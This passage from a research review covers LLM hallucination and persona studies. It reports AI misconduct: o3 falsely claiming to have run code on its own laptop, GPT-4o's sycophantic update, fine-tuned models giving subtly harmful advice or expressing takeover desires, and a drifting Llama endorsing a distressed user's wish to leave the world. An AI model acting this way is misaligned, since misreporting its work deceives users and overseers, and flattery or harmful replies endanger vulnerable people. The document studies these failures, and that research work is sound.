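Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the two-billion-parameter Gemma on 100 questions about unknown names. When they pushed the model along the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer nearly every time. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the model had declined to give Wilson Brown's birthday, but after steering it described a baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

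These pushes were about twice the size of the hidden state itself, so they are better evidence of what the direction can do than of what it normally does. In another test, which avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the chat model ordinarily uses the direction when it declines to answer. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing recognition signal. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

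The recognition signal may influence how well the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it answers. Certain attention heads (components of the attention layers) carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they attend less to unfamiliar names. Steering the signal for a known name towards "unknown" reduced this attention.

A model's own report is a poor substitute for this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Recognition also doesn't guarantee a correct fact. In a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering still worked on this false answer.

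### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The familiar-name mechanism concerns facts a model lacks, but models also make false statements about facts they can produce in other circumstances. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of error in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The researchers first gave each model every question six times, once with the most likely token chosen at each step and five times with some randomness. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, the models had the knowledge for about 66 percent of questions and lacked it for about 30 percent. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 31 and 62 percent.

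They then took the questions that a model could answer and repeated them with different text in front. Some versions asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and one told a badly spelled story about two students and an exam. The models now got 4 to 6 percent of the TriviaQA questions wrong and 7 to 14 percent of the Natural Questions. When a prompt asking for truthful and accurate responses preceded a question about Greenland's national animal, Llama changed its answer from "Polar bear" to "Arctic fox".

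The experiment shows that a model can fail on a question it had just answered correctly six times out of six. It does not show that asking for truth causes errors, because the prompts differed in more than the added instruction. The first round showed the model three example questions with answers, and the second showed only one.

Errors of this kind were a small minority on these questions. Out of 1,000 Natural Questions, Llama would have the knowledge to answer about 308 and would get about 33 of those wrong under the realistic prompts. It would lack the knowledge to answer about 644.

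Simhi and colleagues tested the division by steering the models from the average activations of wrong answers towards those of right ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when a model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of the others. The difference supports the division, though steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected. The few corrections in the second group may mean that a model sometimes has knowledge that six attempts don't reveal.

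A further question is how certain the models were when they got a known fact wrong. Simhi and colleagues used three measures:

- **Probability** of the first token of the answer.
- **Gap** between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens.
- **Semantic entropy**, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

For each certainty measure, the researchers set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer still counted as certain. These high-certainty errors recurred across different prompts more often than chance would predict, so they aren't just noise.

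Chat training seemed to make certainty less informative. About 20 percent of these errors had a probability of 0.5 or more in the base Mistral, and 0.9 or more in the chat version. High-certainty errors also appeared in the larger Gemma-2-27B.

This limits remedies that rely on signs of uncertainty. The answer-twice remedy that Kalai and colleagues tried will probably miss an error the model makes with high certainty, since both answers are likely to be the same. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, probes detected more of these errors than certainty measures or reflection prompts did, but still missed many.

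The study used added text to induce errors, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes. It covered only short answers and counted an answer as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly. A manual check of 40 answers marked wrong found one that was essentially right.

### A direction for making things up

Other research looks for a general tendency to invent, whatever the question. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for finding a direction that corresponds to a character trait. The method starts from the trait's name and a short description. An automated procedure writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, collects the model's responses, and subtracts the average activations of responses without the trait from those of responses with it:

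**v** = average **h** (with the trait) − average **h** (without it)

Anthropic used this method to find vectors for hallucination, sycophancy and "evil" in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers steered the models along the hallucination vector, the models began to make up information. The researchers also tested system prompts that encouraged or discouraged invention to varying degrees. The vector's activity before the reply began predicted how much the model would invent. Related work uses a similar contrast to find the "Assistant Axis", a direction for how closely a model keeps to the Assistant persona.

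The steering shows that this direction can cause a model to invent answers, but not that most everyday hallucinations depend on it. Researchers extracted the direction from replies to prompts that asked for the trait, and a model told to make things up may differ internally from one that lacks the fact it needs to answer a question. Steering against the vectors after training reduced the unwanted traits but also made the models less capable overall.

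Training can move a model along these directions too. Models trained on wrong answers to maths problems hallucinated more and also showed more sycophancy and "evil". Anthropic then used the vectors to rank samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, by how much training on them should increase each trait. Training on the highest-ranked samples did increase the traits. The samples that promoted hallucination included replies to vague requests, and a language model acting as judge had missed some of the problem samples. This result concerns conversations used as training data, so it doesn't establish that a vague request makes an already trained chatbot hallucinate, though that would be worth testing.

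### How well neurons and probes predict hallucinations

If a model's activations reveal an invented answer, a detector could warn the user as the text appears. Its value depends on how well it works on material unlike its training examples.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, had marked which names, dates and citations had support. The probes learned to score each token for hallucination as the model wrote it. For the best version, the researchers also made small adjustments to the model's weights.

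Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used single neurons instead. They trained a classifier on trivia questions with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, leaving fewer than one neuron in a thousand in each of six models. Two groups re-tested this method. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, moved classifiers between six subject areas, and Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, compared three collections of factual questions.

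Most scores below are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct statement. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Gao and colleagues instead report the percentage of answers classified correctly.

| Work | Models | Data like the training set | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 (long factual answers) | 0.91 (medical), 0.88 (maths) |
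| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 70–84% (trivia) | 66–76% (biomedical), 43–97% (invented names) |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Five, 3 to 8 billion | 0.78 (same subject area) | 0.56 (other subject areas) |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 (trivia) | 0.87 (biomedical), 0.72 (web questions) |

The probes for long answers did best, and on Llama-3.3-70B they were well ahead of semantic entropy, which scored 0.71 on the long factual answers. They are still too unreliable to trust on their own. At a setting that wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported names and dates, they catch about 70 percent of the invented ones. In a reply with 18 real items and 2 invented ones, that means an average of about 1.8 false alarms and 1.4 correct warnings. Obeso and colleagues also had the probe stop Llama-3.3-70B when the model seemed about to invent an answer to a short factual question.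 The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

The training data also weakens the probes in two ways. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. The labels also contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items. Because the probes are designed to detect invented names and dates, they can also miss a sentence that falsely connects two real people.

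The evidence on hallucination neurons is weaker. Gao and colleagues' classifiers beat those built on randomly chosen neurons in nearly every test. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented names, where their classifier was right only 43 percent of the time and the one built on random neurons did better.

Vaddi and Vaddi's large drop between subject areas is unclear evidence of a failure to generalise, because their "subjects" included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding vulnerable code. A wrong label on one of these tasks is a mistake, but hardly an invented fact, so the drop reflects the difference between tasks as much as it does hallucination. Cavus and colleagues found better but uneven transfer between collections of factual questions. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, while one trained on biomedical questions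 scored only 0.63 on trivia. The study also kept only questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or not at all, which removes the hardest cases.

These neurons are probably not a distinct source of hallucination. In Cavus and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons the classifier left out, so another run could easily select different ones. No neuron was selected for all three collections. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, whereas removing a cause of false answers should have raised it. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the selection included neurons linked to right answers as well as wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching off or amplifying the neurons they studied had no significant effect on hallucination.

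Gao and colleagues did find an effect on a different kind of behaviour. Amplifying the neurons they studied generally made models more willing to accept false premises, abandon right answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. They take this to mean that the neurons carry a tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one way of complying. That would connect hallucination with sycophancy. The later null results don't contradict this, because they come from tests of factual accuracy, not compliance.

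Developers could also use probes during training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains probes to detect invented names and to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

All the open models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old. Few of the experiments involve models that reason at length or search the web before answering. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to reason step by step, detection improved slightly on average, but the number of selected neurons changed a lot, in one case from 71 to 171. A detector built for direct answers may therefore need retraining for a model that reasons first.

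### Why identical false replies can have different causes

Suppose three chat logs contain the same question about Greenland's national animal and the same wrong reply, "Arctic fox". The replies have different causes, but nothing in the visible text distinguishes them. The first model never learned the answer and chose a likely animal. The second answers "polar bear" when the question comes on its own, but something earlier in the conversation led it to the wrong answer. The third had a system prompt that encouraged embellishment, which pushed its activations towards invention.

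If a model lacks a fact, rewording the question can make it decline or guess differently, but it will give the right answer only by luck. If the model has the fact but answers wrongly, better wording may help it recall the fact. An analyst looking for triggers who pools both kinds of error could find that wording matters on some questions and not on others, without being able to see why.

Asking the same model the plain question several times, as Simhi and colleagues did, roughly indicates whether it has the fact. Measuring its certainty requires token probabilities or many repeated samples, and checking whether it recognised a name requires its activations, none of which a chat log normally contains.

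Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detects invented names in another model's text nearly as well as in the first model's own text. A researcher could run logs from a closed commercial chatbot through an open model and use a probe to flag suspicious dates or citations. But the probe would be using the open model's activations, which could not show why the chatbot wrote the reply.

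## Why trained chatbots sound and act like people

Lacking a fact can lead a chatbot to make up a birthday, but it doesn't explain why Claudius, the Claude model that ran Anthropic's shop, described itself as wearing a blazer. The most developed explanation of such replies is the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant persona. Many characters in the training text are people, so the Assistant picks up human habits unless later training removes them.

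### One character out of many

The account distinguishes the network that computes the next token from the character whose words it generates, though both are usually called "Claude". Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. They are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to the network, but think it makes sense to ask what the character believes, just as a reader can ask what someone in a novel wants.

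Developers can get a crude Assistant out of a base model without any post-training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model answered like the assistant in the samples. Post-training makes the samples unnecessary and adjusts the character's traits. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is not new, and versions of it go back at least to 2022.

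In its strictest form, the account treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) × P(*h*)

Here *h* is a possible character, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the reply in the training example. A character becomes more probable if it was likely to give that reply. Suppose a model starts by assigning a 98 percent probability to a careful programmer and 2 percent to a malicious one, and the training reply adds a security hole to some code. If the careful programmer would do this once in 1,000 times and the malicious one once in 5, the malicious character's probability rises to about 80 percent. In real training, each example changes a model only slightly. Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes somewhat too far, but they still expect training on one habit to bring along the other habits of people who have it.

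### How one habit brings others with it

Several experiments fit this pattern. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, some of its answers expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. In related work, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 1880s. The insecure-code effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. A careful programmer would also comply with that request, so the insecure code is no longer evidence of a malicious character.

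These results were already known when Marks and colleagues explained them, so they are weaker evidence for the explanation. If training on insecure code had only made the models careless, the same account could have explained that too, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss because few living people use those names, and the model's mistake matched the century the names came from.

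In a newer test, *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories on request, all about people helping other people. In 100 of the stories, someone insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary chats in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the rude chats.

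The study describes a possible conflict with the persona selection model here, because the stories contain no AI characters. It is also unclear what the training examples are evidence for. A kind author can write a story about a saboteur, so writing one on request shouldn't suggest that the Assistant is a saboteur.

Other results from the same study fit the account better. In one experiment, helpful characters in stories started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt made the model play a dismissive character, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. The Assistant also picked up more from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. These results suggest that the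 model represents the Assistant as similar to certain kinds of people, and that changing how it writes those people also changes the Assistant.

### Evidence from replies and activations

Marks and colleagues cite several human-sounding habits in chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's use of the phrase "our ancestors." Chatbots also describe themselves as chuckling at a joke. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful material and joy when they solve a difficult programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

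Developers are unlikely to reward panic that makes a model play worse. Marks and colleagues also know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional language, so they attribute such language to human writing. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't inspect the training, and it could reward emotional language indirectly, for example if annotators prefer replies that sound pleased to help.

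Some of what the Assistant inherits comes from writing about AIs rather than humans. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a sentence that broke off after "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and no ordinary training task would reward that goal. The result suggests that the model draws on such writing when it has to fill in a detail about itself. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the unfinished sentence forced the model to name one.

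The evidence from inside the models is stronger, because some of it comes from interventions. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training, which suggests that the model keeps using much the same concepts. When researchers strengthen features that are active on sarcastic or secretive people in the training text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly harmful. In pretraining text, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it increased or reduced the harmful behaviour. The persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy are similar evidence. The Assistant Axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people.

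Marks and colleagues raise a fair objection to their own evidence. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. If so, researchers will find mostly features from pretraining, whether or not those account for most of the model's behavior.

### How complete the account is

Chatbots also make mistakes that no person would make. Some models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Some strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, though a character would have no obvious reason to find them persuasive.

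Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the author rather than the character, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who says so. The explanation is plausible for arithmetic slips, but it makes the account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and inhuman behaviour can be explained as a failure of execution.

It is unclear whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. On one view, known as the "shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. For example, a company that trained for engagement could end up with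 a model that picks whichever character keeps the user talking, even though none of the characters has that aim.

Two observations bear on this question but don't settle it. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the line as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against a hidden agent with steady goals. But the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside the Assistant's turns. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. It gave the outcome that led to the harmless problem 88 percent of the time and the one that led to the poisoning plan 1 percent of the time. Over many variants of this test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability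 of around 50 percent.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can fairly easily select for human concepts such as "helpful", but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues are also unsure about the theory, and expect that much more post-training could produce behaviour that owes little to any inherited character. However, they had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

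The account can explain human-like replies without being complete. It explains better than any rival so far why a chatbot's self-descriptions drift towards human ones when nothing rewards them. It is less useful for predicting how often this happens in a particular product, because that depends on what the developer did next.

### What post-training adds

Post-training shapes the Assistant's manner in at least three ways. The first is imitation of example replies. People and existing models both write these replies, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so a new chatbot can pick up an earlier one's manner of speaking.

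Developers also write down the character they want. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic's "constitutional" method, introduced in December 2022, turns such a document into training data. The model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and to compare answers, which produces preference data without human annotators. Early principles drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Because the document is used to train the model rather than to describe the finished one, readers of chat logs can't learn from it how the chatbot actually behaves.

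Then come rewards, which usually combine several signals. In the simplest case the total reward is a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

where each *r* is one signal, such as correctness, safety or user approval, and each *w* is its weight. Adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the others, even if nobody touches them.

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

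The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

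OpenAI's testing failed to prevent the release of a sycophantic model. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. However, user approval is not a reliable way to detect that a model has learned to please users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

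The episode is good evidence that a training change can alter a chatbot's tone within days, with no change in what users write. It's weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change alone.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

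A controlled experiment on tone gives a clearer result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

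The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the answer, and again with a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

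| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much is at stake | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that it is flat. The abstract describes error rates as 10 to 30 points higher, but the table shows average increases of between 4.9 and 8.6 points on the four sets of questions, which are a better guide to the typical effect. Even these increases are large for models that started with error rates between 4 and 35 percent.

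Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning itself doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Many of the new errors may therefore be like those Simhi and colleagues found, where a model has a fact but doesn't give it.

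This experiment links hallucination to human-like writing more directly than anecdotes do. The researchers tried to change only the style of the replies, and the models made more false statements. The persona selection model offers a natural explanation. People who want to seem kind sometimes soften the truth, and a model that learns to write a warmer character may also learn this habit. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest something similar, but also that earlier preference training may have taught the models to put harmony above honesty. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

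System prompts that asked three of the models to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. A tone instruction that users never see could therefore trigger false answers. It is unclear how much this matters in ordinary use, because messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare, and commercial developers can train for both warmth and accuracy.

### The case of o3's laptop

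In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of an early version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. As Marks and colleagues recount, o3 sometimes claimed to have run the code on its own MacBook Pro. It also blamed an error on miscopying a number by hand from a screen where the line had wrapped. These claims are both hallucinations and human-like responses, and there are three main explanations for them.

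Marks and colleagues interpret this behaviour as coming from a human character carried over from pretraining. A programmer who gives a wrong number may well have run the code on a laptop and miscopied the result, and programmers' writing contains many stories like that. This explains the details of the excuse very well, but not why the behaviour was so striking in o3, since every chatbot learned from human text.

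Another possibility is that training rewarded models for claiming to have checked their work. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* speculates that o3 was rewarded for successful tool calls and that some fake calls got into the training data. A grader who can't see whether the code ran may also prefer an answer that reports a check. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) offers some indirect support. It found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks increased "tool hallucination", in which a model invents or misuses tools, even when the model trained only on mathematics problems without tools. But distilling reasoning into a model, or switching on a reasoning mode, had a similar effect, and further tests pointed to reasoning itself as the cause rather than reinforcement learning in general. The result is therefore consistent with o3 being prone to such claims, but it doesn't show that a reward for confident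 answers caused them.

The remaining explanation is that models like o3 write out hidden reasoning before a reply, which the system may discard before the next turn. If a user then asks how o3 got a number, the model has its visible answer but not the steps behind it, so it has to reconstruct them. This would account for elaborate excuses under questioning, but not for a false claim in the first reply. It also doesn't explain why the model makes up a history instead of saying that it no longer has access to its reasoning.

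One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend on documents it had read in 36 seconds. The persona explanation looks strongest in this case because few users would rate an answer higher for taking a weekend, although a grader who looked for signs of effort might.

These explanations are largely compatible. Once its earlier reasoning is discarded, the model has no record of it. Rewards may discourage the model from admitting this, and human writing supplies excuses it can give instead, such as having used a laptop. OpenAI could test part of this explanation by keeping the hidden reasoning in place and counting how often the excuses still appear. Nobody can run that test using a log that contains only the visible messages.

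### A sense in which post-training makes models less human-like

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) use "human-like" to mean good at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. A model can be good at that without ever claiming to have a body, so their finding doesn't contradict the points above.

Their collection, Psych-201, holds transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. The model reads the transcript up to a response, and the researchers record the probability it gives to what the participant actually did. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

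NLL = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(responseᵢ | transcript so far)

Lower scores mean better predictions. In the published example, the participant indicated that "seaplane" is not a word. A model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average differences were small, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But the gap has grown from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as base models kept improving. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people show.

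All of this is roughly what the persona selection model would predict. A base model can imitate both careless and careful participants. Post-training makes it mostly play a knowledgeable, helpful character, who would rarely get "seaplane" wrong. That character can say "our ancestors" and still be a poor guide to what the average person would do.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea that models contain detailed simulations of people. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar information to the prompt hardly improved predictions of that person's responses. This was true of base models too, and even in experiments where behaviour is known to vary with age. A model's characters may be convincing as types without closely matching real individuals.

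Whether post-training reduces this kind of likeness depends on what the developers train for. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments. In tasks it had not seen, Centaur predicted behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

### Whether to train models to deny having feelings

If human-like talk comes from training text, developers can train it away, most obviously by teaching the model to say that it has no feelings. Marks and colleagues list three alternatives: train whichever emotional style users like best, interfere as little as possible, or teach the model a stock answer that whether it has feelings is an open question and that it learned to give this answer. They don't claim to know which is best, but they argue that flat denials could backfire.

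Marks and colleagues argue that training examples act as evidence about a character. Human-like characters normally have feelings, so if the model has already given the Assistant human traits, a denial of feelings may fit best with a character who has them and hides them. Training on the denial would then strengthen the wrong traits, such as a willingness to lie or resentment towards the developer. They make the same point about confidential system prompts. Teaching a model to claim it doesn't know its instructions trains it to lie, which can be avoided by teaching it to say it can't share them.

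There is also a good case against leaving a chatbot's emotional expressions alone in training. A chatbot that speaks of loneliness or joy encourages users to treat it as a person, though such talk is poor evidence of any inner state. Marks and colleagues concede that, if left alone, these expressions would probably just mimic common ones in the pretraining text, including those of earlier chatbots. A system so unlike a human brain is unlikely to have exactly the feelings that people write about. Leaving the expressions alone is not a neutral choice, because the training text has already determined what the chatbot will claim.

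The backfire argument also depends on the model treating the denial as false. Kaiser and Enderby found no clear sign of that in open models, which counts against the idea that the character is suppressing what it believes. But their result doesn't show that the denials are correct, because training can teach a model to believe a claim as easily as to repeat it.

A flat denial of feelings also claims more than anyone knows. A developer who mainly wants to avoid misleading users could have the chatbot say that its emotional language comes from human writing and doesn't show whether it feels anything. That would be accurate whether or not the chatbot has feelings, and it wouldn't teach the model to play a dishonest character. To test whether denials make a model lie more in general, researchers could train one copy to deny having feelings and another to express uncertainty, then compare how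 often each lies about unrelated things.

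## How a conversation can make a chatbot more human-like

The same trained model can write impersonally in one conversation and like a close friend in another. To find out why, researchers keep the model fixed and vary what the user writes, usually by having a second language model play the user. Much of this work studies *persona drift*, in which a model moves away from its Assistant persona during a conversation.

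### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how Assistant-like a model is at a given moment, using three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Combining the prompts with the questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model removed the replies that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a *role vector*.

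The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The *Assistant Axis* is a difference of means:

**a** = average **h** (default Assistant) − average of the role vectors

Only replies that played the role fully, without mentioning being an AI, count towards the second term.

The difference between two averages can always be calculated, so the formula alone doesn't show that the models represent anything like "being the Assistant". Better evidence comes from an analysis that looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant lay close to one end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. But the directions that separate roles account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat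 replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the Assistant.

Steering along the axis changes what a model claims about itself. Lu and colleagues chose roles that the models normally play while still calling themselves AI. Qwen, playing an economist, said that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, the steered model called itself "Alex Carter" and claimed more than ten years of experience. Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma mostly nonhuman ones. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

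These experiments show that pushing a model away from the Assistant can cause it to invent a human past, at least when a prompt has already given it a role. But a chatbot can also seem human-like, by sounding warm and sympathetic, without leaving the Assistant persona. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants.

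### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they invented five users with short backstories and gave each 20 topics. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the user, and the tested models received no system prompt.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range on the axis. They moved much further from the Assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

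The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning and compared the groups that came before the most and least Assistant-like replies.

| Before less Assistant-like replies | Before more Assistant-like replies |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself | Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Editing and refinement |
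| Revealing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

The meaning of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its earlier position. This is plausible, but the regression didn't include the earlier position as a predictor. Some of its predictive power may also come simply from distinguishing coding messages from emotional ones.

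If they are right, "drift" is a slightly misleading word. A user's messages may become more personal from turn to turn, and the model may simply respond to each one. An intimate message would then have much the same effect at the start of a conversation as at the end.

The researchers chose the subjects, so the experiment is good evidence that the subject of a conversation affects the model's position. It doesn't identify the trigger, because therapy-like conversations differ from coding ones in vocabulary, purpose and many other respects. The table is even weaker evidence, because nobody added or removed one type of message while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed. A more controlled test would add a sentence about the user's distress to a coding question.

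### Harmful replies and activation capping

Some of the simulated conversations went badly wrong. In one, a user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen hedged carefully at first but ended up calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama told a distressed user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

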